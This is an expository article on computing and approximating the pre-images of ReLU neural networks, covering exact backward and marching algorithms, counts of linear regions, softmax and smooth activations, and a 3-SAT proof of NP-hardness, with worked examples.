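# Pre-images of neural networks: why exact computation is intractable and how they are approximated

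## What a pre-image is

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the sensor readings of a robot, and computes another list of numbers, such as a score for each possible label or a motor command. The pre-image of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into that set. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) uses the example of a network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The pre-image of "right" contains every combination of cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and angular velocity for which the network pushes right.

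Control engineers call a pre-image a backward reachable set. An explicit description of this set would let them find the starting states from which a system ends in failure, or explain why a network makes the decisions it does. Albool and Shoukry (2026) list both uses in *BernBRS* and add that backward analysis has received less attention than forward analysis and remains notoriously difficult.

### Layers, images and pre-images

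A network consists of layers. In the notation of Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, a layer computes

ℓ(x) = α(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The map from x to Wx + b is affine, meaning linear apart from the constant shift b. The activation function α then acts on each coordinate of the result separately, and each coordinate together with its activation is a neuron. Most work on pre-images concerns the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with k layers is the composition N = ℓk ∘ … ∘ ℓ1: the first layer acts on the input, and every later layer acts on the output of the one before it. The last layer often has no activation function.

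For any function f, the image of a set X of inputs is the set of outputs that f produces from it, f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}. The pre-image of a set Y of outputs is the set of inputs that f maps into Y, f⁻¹(Y) = {x : f(x) ∈ Y}. Pre-images can differ greatly in size, even for ReLU as a function of one variable. ReLU(x) = 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the pre-image of 0 is a half-line. The pre-image of 3 is the single point 3, and the pre-image of −1 is empty because ReLU never produces a negative number. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out that with more inputs the half-line becomes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

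Unbounded sets are awkward in practice and often meaningless, since pixel values, for example, are bounded. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the restricted pre-image as the part of the pre-image that lies inside a chosen input domain C. The domain is usually a box, with one interval for each input coordinate. If C is the interval [−5, 5], the restricted pre-image of 0 under ReLU is [−5, 0]. The restriction also guarantees a finite volume, so one can ask what share of the domain leads to a given output.

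For a whole network, the pre-image comes from working backwards through the layers. Suppose N(x) = ℓ2(ℓ1(x)). An input x belongs to the pre-image of Y exactly when ℓ2 maps ℓ1(x) into Y, in other words when ℓ1(x) lies in ℓ2⁻¹(Y). Hence

N⁻¹(Y) = ℓ1⁻¹(ℓ2⁻¹(Y)),

and the last layer comes first. The same argument covers any number of layers, and within a layer it puts the activation function before the affine map. No layer has to be invertible for this. If the inequalities Cy ≤ d describe the target set, its pre-image under y = Wx + b is the set of x with C(Wx + b) ≤ d. This is plain substitution, and it works for every matrix W.

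A small network, which later sections use again, makes the procedure concrete. Let

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

on the square where x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. Which inputs give the output 0? The last layer adds two numbers. Both come out of a ReLU, so neither is negative, and their sum is 0 only if both are 0. A ReLU gives 0 exactly when its own input is at most 0. The conditions on the original inputs are therefore x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which together amount to x1 ≤ −|x2|. Inside the square this is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and it covers a quarter of the area. Both neurons are off throughout the triangle. For many other targets several combinations of "on" and "off" contribute, and the pre-image then consists of several pieces.

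### Inverse functions, reconstructed inputs and forward bounds

The notation f⁻¹ here denotes a pre-image, which exists even when f has no inverse function assigning to each output the one input that produced it. ReLU networks generally have no inverse function, because a ReLU sends all negative numbers to 0. For example, the image of X = [−2, −1] under ReLU is the single number 0, but the pre-image of 0 is the whole half-line x ≤ 0. Forets and Schilling give the general rule that X always lies inside f⁻¹(f(X)), and equality is certain only when f is injective, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same output. Researchers do build networks that are invertible by design, but Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, object that these do not fit problems in which many inputs can attain the same output, such as an engineering task where many designs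 meet the same safety level.

Another line of work, called inverting a network, looks for individual inputs that yield a prescribed output. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) generate images that look like random noise but get near-perfect scores for the chosen class from the classifiers they tried. Each image belongs to the pre-image of that class, so a single one proves that the pre-image is not empty. The images also show that the pre-image of a class can contain inputs that no person would assign to that class. But finding more of them proves nothing about the inputs in between, and a failed search does not prove that the pre-image is empty.

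Ordinary verification of neural networks works forwards, fixing a set of inputs, such as all small changes to one photograph, and bounding the outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, forward verification determines whether f(x) lies in the target set for every x in C, while a pre-image describes where in C this happens. In the example network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2 on the square, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but loose, since the largest value f takes is 2. Even the exact image, the interval [0, 2], shows only that some input gives 0, and the triangle cannot be recovered from it.

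Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, write both tasks as optimisation problems. The forward problem is to minimise cᵀf(x), a weighted sum of outputs, over a known set of inputs. The backward problem is to minimise cᵀx, a weighted sum of inputs, over all x in the domain for which f(x) lies in the target set. Fast forward verifiers do not simply carry over to the backward problem, because they need tight bounds on the neurons in the middle of the network and use only the constraints on the input. In the backward problem the input may lie anywhere in the valid domain, so the useful information is in the constraint on the output, and the bounds obtained without it are what Kotha and colleagues call "almost vacuous".

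Forward analysis sometimes doesn't show where to look for a pre-image. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to imitate the parabola x²/20, using 100 samples between −20 and 20. They then asked which inputs make the network output a value between 100 and 105. The parabola never rises above 20 on the training interval, so the training data contained no candidates to test. The network's exact pre-image is two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48], whereas the parabola's is [44.72, 45.83] and its mirror image. The network generalises badly, and its pre-image reflects its errors. Hess and Feuerriegel make the same distinction when they call a pre-image "exact", by which they mean exact for the learned model, which can differ from the function it was meant to learn.

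### Over- and under-approximations

A single linear inequality cᵀx ≤ d defines a half-space. A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope, such as the triangle above in the input space. Many conditions on a network's output define polyhedra. For example, the condition that label 1 gets the highest of four scores defines the polyhedron y1 ≥ y2, y1 ≥ y3, y1 ≥ y4 in the output space. Under a ReLU network, the pre-image of a polyhedron is a union of polyhedra, possibly very many of them.

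Most methods therefore compute a simpler set, either an over-approximation, which is proved to contain the whole pre-image, or an under-approximation, which is proved to lie inside it. A method is sound if the containment holds for every input, with no probability of error.

Over- and under-approximations prove different things about a set W of inputs, as Dathathri and colleagues explain. To prove that no input in W leads to an output in S, one computes an over-approximation of the pre-image of S and checks that it is disjoint from W. This works because the over-approximation contains every input that leads to S. To prove that every input in W leads to S, one computes an under-approximation and checks that it contains W. Neither proof works with the other kind of approximation. An over-approximation can contain W even if no input in W leads to S, and an under-approximation can be disjoint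 from W even if some inputs in W do lead to S.

For the triangle, the box with x1 between −1 and 0 and x2 between −1 and 1 is an over-approximation. The box with x1 between −1 and −1/2 and x2 between −1/2 and 1/2 is an under-approximation. No input with x1 > 0 gives 0, because all such inputs lie outside the larger box, while every input in the smaller box gives 0. Points in the larger box but outside the smaller one may or may not give 0. For example, the network outputs 0 at (−0.2, 0) and 0.6 at (−0.2, 0.8). One can check a single point by running the network, but checking a region requires a tighter approximation. The usual measure of tightness is the approximation ratio, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true pre-image. Here it is 2 for the larger box and 0.5 for the smaller one.

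Volumes can also be used to check claims about proportions, such as "at least 90 per cent of these inputs lead to the target", which Zhang and colleagues consider. Only an under-approximation can prove such a claim, because its volume is a lower bound on the volume of the pre-image. An over-approximation gives an upper bound. From the two boxes, we can prove that between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the square gives 0, and the true figure is 25 per cent.

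Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, regard under-approximations as the stronger guarantee of compliance, since every input in the set meets the specification. That is right when the target is desirable, but a failure target calls for an over-approximation. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, need both, because they study machines that a network steers through many time steps under disturbances. To prove that the machine avoids unsafe states, they have to show that the set of states that *may* lead there contains no starting state, and an over-approximation of that set is enough. To prove that it reaches its goal, they have to show that the set of states that *must* lead there contains every starting state, which requires an under-approximation.

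When a network has only two possible outputs, such as "left" and "right" for a cart, any input outside an over-approximation of the pre-image of "left" must produce "right". Dathathri and colleagues therefore under-approximate the pre-image of one action by taking the complement of the over-approximation for the other.

### What "intractable" means

Dathathri and colleagues write in their abstract that "it is well-known that explicit computation of pre-images is intractable". This statement contains two claims. The first is that the answer may be too long to write down. In their introduction, they write that high-dimensional shapes "often do not have polynomial-size representations", which means that the description can grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. The second is that even part of the answer, such as a single input in the pre-image or the fact that there is none,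 may take too long to find. Kotha and colleagues mean both when they call "precisely computing or expressing" the pre-image intractable in general.

Neither claim follows from the other. An empty pre-image has the shortest possible description, but proving that it is empty may still take exponential time. If length were the only difficulty, a program might still find one piece of the pre-image quickly. The distinction matters for approximations because a box has a short description however complicated the pre-image is, but proving that a *tight* box contains the pre-image can still be very slow.

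Computer scientists express the second claim with complexity classes. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows like a polynomial in the problem size n, such as n³, and inefficient if it grows like 2ⁿ.

- **NP-hard.** NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.
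- **coNP.** This is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is the pre-image empty?" is of this kind for ReLU networks, since one input that leads to the target refutes it.
- **#P** (read "sharp P"). This class contains counting problems, which ask how many such proofs a question in NP has. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them, and so also at least as hard as the yes-or-no questions, because a count shows whether the number is zero.

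*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) both describe exact computation of the pre-image as #P-hard. Such results concern the worst case over all networks and targets, so some pre-images, like the triangle, can still be short and quick to find.

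## Computing a pre-image exactly, and how many pieces it has

A ReLU network is affine on any region of inputs where no neuron switches between on and off. One can therefore compute a pre-image exactly by solving a linear problem for each combination of on and off neurons and collecting the solutions. Forets and Schilling give such an algorithm for networks whose activation functions consist of finitely many affine pieces, building on an older method by Maire. It always gives the right answer, but the number of combinations limits it to small networks.

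### The backward algorithm

The algorithm takes a target set Cy ≤ d back through the network layer by layer. For an affine map y = Wx + b, the substitution described earlier gives

CWx ≤ d − Cb.

This pre-image is again a polyhedron, with as many inequalities as before. Forets and Schilling give the example of the map −0.46x1 + 0.32x2 + 2 with the target interval [2, 3]. The pre-image is the set where 0 ≤ −0.46x1 + 0.32x2 ≤ 1, which is an infinite band in the plane because one output cannot determine two inputs. Some of the new inequalities may be redundant, and if some contradict each other, the pre-image is empty.

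For a ReLU layer with n neurons, the algorithm fixes a sign pattern, which means that it decides for each neuron whether its input z is positive or negative. Under a fixed pattern, ReLU multiplies the positive coordinates by 1 and the negative ones by 0. Let D be the diagonal matrix that contains these ones and zeros. The pattern then contributes the polyhedron

{z : CDz ≤ d, with zi ≥ 0 for every neuron that is on and zi ≤ 0 for every neuron that is off},

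and the pre-image under the whole layer is the union of these polyhedra over all 2ⁿ patterns. Neighbouring polyhedra share the boundary zi = 0, which does no harm because ReLU gives 0 there under either sign. Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the same formula.

Forets and Schilling continue their example by computing the pre-image of the band under two ReLU neurons. There are four patterns:

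- With both neurons on, the piece is the part of the band where x1 and x2 are positive.
- With only the second neuron on, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.32x2 ≤ 1. The piece is the half-strip where x1 ≤ 0 and x2 lies between 0 and 3.125.
- With only the first neuron on, the condition becomes 0 ≤ −0.46x1 ≤ 1. No positive x1 satisfies it, so this pattern contributes nothing.
- With both neurons off, ReLU outputs (0, 0), which lies in the band. The whole quadrant of negative inputs therefore belongs to the pre-image.

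When all neurons are off, the algorithm only has to check a single point, the origin, and then adds either everything or nothing.

The algorithm can pass each of the resulting polyhedra back through the next layer separately, because the pre-image of a union is the union of the pre-images. Each polyhedron may split into 2ⁿ again, so k layers of n ReLU neurons can produce as many as 2^(kn) polyhedra. Forets and Schilling take the order of this number from a 2014 paper by Montúfar and colleagues, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. For an activation function with b affine pieces, the number can be as high as b^(kn).

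Many of the polyhedra are empty. In Forets and Schilling's experiments with many neurons per layer, most of them were. An empty polyhedron can be detected by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with linear constraints. But an algorithm that generates the patterns one by one still has to check each pattern before discarding it.

The method covers more than plain ReLU layers. Matoba and Fleuret point out that convolutions and average pooling are affine, and that one can build max-pooling from ReLU and affine maps. They also treat residual blocks, which add a layer's input back to its output and so compute W2 ReLU(W1x) + x. For a fixed sign pattern this is an affine map with matrix W2DW1 + I, so the same argument applies. In principle, the exact algorithm therefore works for image classifiers too.

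### The example network for outputs of at least 1

The example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has two neurons and therefore four activation patterns. The diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles of area 1, each with its own pattern. The last layer adds the two ReLU outputs, so for the target y ≥ 1 their sum has to be at least 1.

| Neuron x1 + x2 | Neuron x1 − x2 | Triangle | f in this triangle | Condition for y ≥ 1 | Area of the piece |
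|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 2x1 | x1 ≥ 1/2 | 0.75 |
| on | off | upper | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| off | on | lower | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1 | 0.25 |
| off | off | left | 0 | never true | 0 |

Three of the four patterns contribute a piece. Since f is never smaller than 2x1, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, we can drop the restriction to triangles and describe the pre-image as the part of the square where at least one of x1 ≥ 1/2, x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1 holds. Its area is 1.25 out of 4, so 31.25 per cent of the square leads to an output of at least 1.

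The pre-image is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) both give the output 1, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives 0. Every polytope is convex, so a single polytope cannot describe this pre-image. Two are not enough either, because the point (1/2, 0) also gives 1, and its midpoint with each of the other two points gives only 0.75. No polytope inside the pre-image can contain two of these three points, so any exact description needs at least three polytopes.

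The algorithm doesn't always find the shortest description. For the target y ≤ 1, it returns four pieces, one from each triangle, but together they form a single polytope, given by x1 ≤ 1/2, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1 inside the square. So a large number of pieces in a program's output doesn't prove that the pre-image is complicated. Proving that requires an argument like the one about the three points.

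### Pre-images that need exponentially many pieces

Such an argument works for a very small network. The tent map on the interval [0, 1] is

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

The second neuron is off up to x = 1/2, so T(x) = 2x there. After that it is on, so T(x) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent. Applying T k times in a row gives a network with k hidden layers of two neurons each, or 2k neurons in all.

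For the target y ≥ 1/2 and k = 1, the pre-image is the interval [1/4, 3/4]. For k = 2, T(x) must lie in [1/4, 3/4], so x must lie in [1/8, 3/8] or [5/8, 7/8]. Each further copy of T doubles the number of intervals, because T takes each value below 1 twice, once while rising and once while falling. The pre-image of an interval that stops short of 1 is therefore two separate intervals, mirror images of each other and each half as long as the original. After k steps there are 2^(k−1) separate intervals of length 2^(−k), which together cover half of [0, 1]. With 60 neurons, k is 30 and there are 536,870,912 intervals.

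No shorter list of polyhedra can describe the pre-image exactly, because a polyhedron on a line is an interval, and an interval that contains points from two of the pieces also contains the gap between them. This argument depends only on counting the pieces, so it would hold even if every problem in NP had an efficient algorithm. The network has fewer than 200 weights and constants, but the end points of the intervals take up about 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

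The tent-map network has only one input and gets its many pieces from depth. A network with a single hidden layer can have just as many if it has enough inputs. Consider

g(x) = |x1| + |x2| + … + |xn|, where |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which uses 2n neurons, and again the target y ≥ 1. Look at the 2ⁿ points whose coordinates are all either 1/n or −1/n. Each of them gives exactly 1. Two different points have opposite signs in at least one coordinate, so their midpoint has a 0 there and gives less than 1. Each polytope inside the pre-image can contain at most one of these points, and an exact description needs at least 2ⁿ polytopes. For 30 inputs and 60 neurons that is more than a billion. Even the opposite target, y ≤ 1, does not help much. Its pre-image is a single polytope, but one with 2ⁿ faces, and describing it takes an inequality for each face.

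These sets do have short descriptions. The network itself is one, since an input x belongs to the pre-image exactly when the network's output on x is at least 1/2. The tent map also has a one-line formula: for k = 30, the pre-image consists of all points within 2^(−31) of an odd multiple of 2^(−30). So the claim that a pre-image has no short description is false unless it specifies which kinds of description count.

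Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, call a representation of a piecewise-affine function explicit if it lists every polyhedron together with the affine function that applies on it. A ReLU network represents the same function implicitly, through its weights. For a pre-image, "explicit" should mean a list of polyhedra, each with its inequalities.

The list of pieces is useful because solving a linear program for each piece shows whether the pre-image overlaps with another polyhedron, such as a set of dangerous states, or how large x1 can get inside the pre-image. Running the network only tests one input at a time. Some pre-images have a short, useful format, such as the formula for the tent map. A format that is short, useful and quick to compute for every network is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether a pre-image is empty is NP-hard.

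### What exact solvers have handled

Matoba and Fleuret wanted exact pre-images for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Its network takes the relative position of another aircraft and the angle between the two courses, and recommends one of five actions: a strong or weak turn to either side, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). To check whether a pilot who follows this advice could have a near-collision, Julian and Kochenderfer had divided the input space into small cells and tracked which cells an encounter could pass through. Their method assigns both recommendations to a cell on the border between them, even though many points in the cell get only one, so the analysis includes encounters that can never happen.

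Finer cells reduce the error slowly. Matoba and Fleuret found that a cell's eight corners did not all get the same advice in 5.1 per cent of cells with 40 divisions per coordinate (64,000 cells), and in 1.0 per cent with 200 divisions (8 million cells). The error can also grow over the time steps of an encounter, since each wrongly included cell leads to others. Exact pre-images of the five recommendations remove this error because they follow the network's own borders.

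The network in their demonstration had only 16 neurons and an accuracy of about 96 per cent. They chose it "for computational ease" and also fixed the angle between the courses, which left two inputs. The paper gives no running times, but the later *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), a forerunner of PREMAP, reports some for the exact method on two tasks. One network has 20 neurons and decides which of four parking spaces a point in the plane belongs to. The pre-image of one space consisted of 10 polytopes and took 3,111 seconds to compute. For aircraft networks with 21 neurons, the figures were 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds.

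In Zhang and colleagues' results for all four parking spaces, the pre-images have between 7 and 20 polytopes, but each takes between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds to compute. The program evidently spends most of its time on something other than the polytopes it returns. Twenty neurons have 2²⁰ sign patterns, about a million, and 21 neurons have twice as many. Dividing the times by these numbers gives about 3 milliseconds per pattern in both cases, as one would expect if the program checked nearly every pattern and found nearly all of them empty. At the same rate, a network with 40 neurons would take about a century. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* also used control networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons, which the exact method could not handle.

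Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a pre-image is roughly as hard as verifying a single property, since both may have to go through all sign patterns in the worst case. For particular networks, however, computing the pre-image can be much harder. In the tent-map network with 60 neurons, the input 2^(−30) gives the output 1, which shows that the network's output can reach 1/2. Computing the pre-image still requires listing half a billion intervals.

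In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) aim for a more general formula, one that gives the pre-image of any output y. They keep y as a symbol and solve each layer's equations for its inputs. If a layer has more inputs than outputs, some inputs stay free and appear in the formula as parameters. Each sign pattern has its own formula and its own inequalities for the parameters, so a network with n hidden and output neurons in total has 2^n solution sets.

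Nancy and colleagues solve the inequalities by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds, so 10 bounds of each kind become 100 inequalities. Repeating this for many variables makes the total time doubly exponential. They also assume that all square weight matrices are invertible, which is true of almost all random matrices but need not be true of a network whose weights have been deliberately removed. They report no experiments, and suggest computing only some of the solution sets in practice, which would not give the complete pre-image.

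### Visiting only the regions that exist

Most sign patterns in the parking network belong to no input. Vincent and Schwager's method, Reachable Polyhedral Marching, never generates such patterns, because it moves from one linear region to the next:

1. Run the network on some input and record which neurons are on.
2. With this activation pattern fixed, the input of every neuron is an affine function of x. Its sign gives one inequality per neuron, and together they define the linear region around the starting point.
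3. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test an inequality, a linear program checks whether the others already imply it. A cheaper test with bounding boxes can remove up to 90 per cent of the redundant ones beforehand.
4. Each remaining inequality is a face of the region, with another region behind it. Work out the activation pattern there and repeat the procedure until no unvisited region remains.

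On each region the network is a single affine map, so the affine rule gives that region's piece of the pre-image. In the example network, both neurons are on at the starting point (0.5, 0), which gives the right-hand triangle. Crossing its two diagonal sides leads to the upper and lower triangles, and either of those leads to the left-hand triangle.

The fourth step is complicated because neighbouring regions can differ in more than one neuron. In |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for example, both neurons switch at x = 0. Vincent and Schwager therefore prove a theorem that determines which neurons have to switch at a given face, including neurons in later layers. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes neighbouring regions as differing in exactly one neuron, which isn't always true.

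Marching also adds one complete piece of the pre-image at a time, so it can stop as soon as it finds a dangerous input. Methods that go layer by layer have the pre-image only once they finish. Vincent and Schwager tested marching on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 collision avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. They checked whether a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that violate this property, the program found a violation in 0.01 seconds, against 5 to 7 seconds for the fastest earlier exact method. For two networks that satisfy it, the program had to visit every region in the relevant part of the input space, which took 20 and 32 seconds, against 9 and 17 for the earlier method.

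Their largest computation was for an aircraft that steers along a runway using camera images. They represented the camera, the controller and the aircraft's motion with one ReLU network that had only two inputs, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. The network had 93,298 linear regions, and finding them took 44 hours, or about 1.7 seconds per region.

Marching can skip most of the regions if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning that it has a continuous inverse. The pre-image of a connected set is then also connected, so marching can start inside the pre-image and ignore every region that does not touch a piece already found. Vincent and Schwager used this for a network that had learned the motion of an oscillator. Ten time steps had 33,946 regions, but the program visited only 2,735 of them and finished in 1 minute instead of 16. They were surprised to find that several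 networks were homeomorphisms without special training. The tent map is not a homeomorphism, because it sends two inputs to almost every output. Its pre-image falls into separate pieces, and a search that starts in one would miss the others.

Computer graphics has a similar technique. Some programs store a three-dimensional shape as a network whose output is 0 exactly on the shape's surface, so the surface is the pre-image of 0. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) describes Analytical Marching, a method by Lei and colleagues that starts from one point on the surface and follows the surface from region to region. The alternative, region subdivision, starts with the whole input domain and, for each neuron in turn, cuts every existing region that the neuron's boundary crosses. This repeats work because neighbouring regions share edges, so the paper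 proposes cutting the edges instead.

All of these methods skip empty patterns, but they still have to write down every piece that exists. Whether they can handle a network therefore depends on how many linear regions it has.

### How many linear regions trained networks have

The worst case is exponential, as the tent map shows with its 2^k linear regions for 2k neurons. Typical networks have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick reported this in 2019 in a paper with the title *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, which Matoba and Fleuret cite as a reason for hope. According to Vincent and Schwager, a better estimate than 2^N for a network with N neurons and n inputs is Nⁿ. Their own networks with two inputs allow a comparison:

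| Network | Neurons N | 2^N | N² | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20 | about 1 million | 400 | 166 |
| Oscillator, one time step | 40 | about 1 trillion | 1,600 | 248 |
| Oscillator, ten time steps | 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | 160,000 | 33,946 |

The estimate is too high by a factor of two to seven, while 2^N is off by many orders of magnitude. The ten-step oscillator network consists of ten copies of the one-step network, just as the tent-map network consists of copies of T. The nine extra copies multiplied the number of regions by about 137. If the number had doubled with each copy, as it does for the tent map, it would have grown by a factor of 512.

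Geometry explains why two inputs keep the number down. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the input plane, and N lines cut the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For 16 neurons that is 137 regions, although there are 65,536 sign patterns. With n inputs, N hyperplanes make at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N neurons. For fixed n this grows like Nⁿ. Deeper layers bend the boundaries and can create many more regions, but in the networks in the table they did not.

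This makes exact computation feasible with two or three inputs, up to perhaps a hundred thousand regions. With more inputs it soon stops helping, because n is in the exponent. For an ACAS Xu network over all five inputs, Nⁿ is 300⁵, or 2.4 trillion. At 1.7 seconds per region, listing them would take about 130,000 years. That estimate may well be too high, but Vincent and Schwager found 10⁵ to 10⁶ regions in given input sets even for networks with a few hundred neurons. They know of no accurate way to predict the number without counting.

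For images the saving disappears, because the sum above equals 2^N when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* uses a classifier for handwritten digits with 784 pixels as inputs and six layers of 100 neurons. Unless the weights of the first layer are linearly dependent, that layer alone divides the input space into 2¹⁰⁰ regions, one for each sign pattern, and the other five layers can divide these further. Some of these regions may contain no valid images, and the many regions in a particular pre-image may merge into a few pieces, as they did for the target y ≤ 1 in the example network. But an exact solver that goes through the regions has to visit them before it can merge them.

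*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* proposes exploring only the regions that a system reaches in normal operation, since many others are rare or lie far outside its working range. This can make the task manageable, and most neurons never switch within a small enough input domain. The resulting pre-image is exact within the explored part of the input space but does not cover inputs elsewhere.

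### Smooth activations and softmax

Everything so far depends on activation functions with finitely many affine pieces. Smooth functions such as tanh, which rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, have none. For the network tanh(x1) + tanh(x2) and the target y ≥ 1, the smallest x2 that reaches the target approaches 0 as x1 grows but never reaches it. The boundary of the pre-image is a curve with no straight segment, whereas a finite union of polygons has a boundary of finitely many straight segments. The pre-image therefore cannot be described exactly by finitely many polyhedra.

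A smooth activation in the output layer does not prevent exact computation if it acts on each output separately and always increases. For example, tanh(z) ≥ 1/2 is equivalent to z ≥ 0.549, so one can restate the target in terms of z and continue with the affine rule. Nancy and colleagues use this to allow such functions in the output layer, but their method cannot in general handle them in hidden layers. For hidden layers, Forets and Schilling suggest replacing the smooth function with a piecewise-affine approximation. The algorithm then computes the exact pre-image for the altered network, so any claim about the original network must account for the approximation error.

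Softmax, which many classifiers use as their last step, turns the scores y1, …, ym into probabilities by dividing each exp(yi) by the sum of all of them. Matoba and Fleuret note that linear conditions on the probabilities do not in general give a polytope of scores. With three labels, for example, label 1 has a probability of at least 0.9 exactly when

exp(y2 − y1) + exp(y3 − y1) ≤ 1/9,

and the boundary of this set is curved. With only two labels the condition becomes y1 − y2 ≥ ln 9, which is a half-space. The difficulty also vanishes, for any number of labels, if one only asks which label is the most probable. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so one can leave it out and use the inequalities y1 ≥ y2, y1 ≥ y3 and so on as the target.

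## Why no efficient algorithm is expected

Listing every piece of a pre-image is often unnecessary. An engineer may only want to know whether the pre-image is empty, find one input in it, or compute its volume. These problems have short answers, so the half a billion intervals of the tent-map network don't show that any of them is hard. However, one fairly small construction proves that all three are hard, and that listing the pieces is too.

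### A network that encodes 3-SAT

The construction starts from 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-hard. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", as in "x1 or not x2 or x4", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them. A reduction efficiently turns every 3-SAT formula into an equivalent question about a network. An efficient algorithm for the network question would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, so the network question is NP-hard too.

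Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give a reduction that needs only one hidden layer. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the input domain is the box where every xi lies between 0 and 1. An input such as 0.4 stands for neither true nor false, so the network has to exclude it. For this purpose it has two neurons per variable, which together compute

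ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2) = |xi − 1/2|.

Within the domain this is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only at 0 and 1. The sum over all n variables therefore equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1.

One more neuron per clause checks whether the clause is true. Let l be the value of a literal, which is xi for a variable and 1 − xi for its negation. The neuron computes

ReLU(1 − l1 − l2 − l3).

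If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this clause term is 1 when all three literals are false and 0 when at least one is true. The output layer subtracts the clause terms from the sum over the variables:

y = |x1 − 1/2| + … + |xn − 1/2| − (sum of the m clause terms).

No clause term is negative, so y cannot exceed n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause term is 0. So the pre-image of the output n/2 is the set of satisfying assignments. The network has 2n + m neurons, and writing it down takes only slightly longer than writing down the formula.

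A clause with only two literals, "x1 or x2", is enough to see it work. The network is

y = |x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2),

and the target is 1. The inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1. The input (0, 0) gives 0, because the clause term is 1 there. At (1/2, 1/2) the clause term is 0, but so are both absolute values, and the output is again 0.

### Deciding, finding, listing and counting

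The pre-image of n/2 is empty exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. An efficient test for emptiness would therefore solve 3-SAT.

Finding a member of the pre-image is no easier than testing whether one exists, even when one is guaranteed to exist. Suppose that a program always finds a member within n³ steps if there is one. We could run it for n³ steps on the network built from any 3-SAT formula and check its answer. If it has not produced a satisfying assignment by then, there is none, so the program would decide 3-SAT. Conversely, we could use an efficient test for emptiness to find a member quickly. If the pre-image is not empty, we fix x1 at 0 and test again. If the pre-image has become empty, we fix x1 at 1 instead. We then do the same for x2 and each remaining input, so after n rounds every input has a value.

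Even an algorithm that lists all pieces in time polynomial in the length of its output would solve 3-SAT quickly. An unsatisfiable formula gives an empty list, so the algorithm would have to finish on it within a short time limit. If it is still running after that limit, the formula must have a solution.

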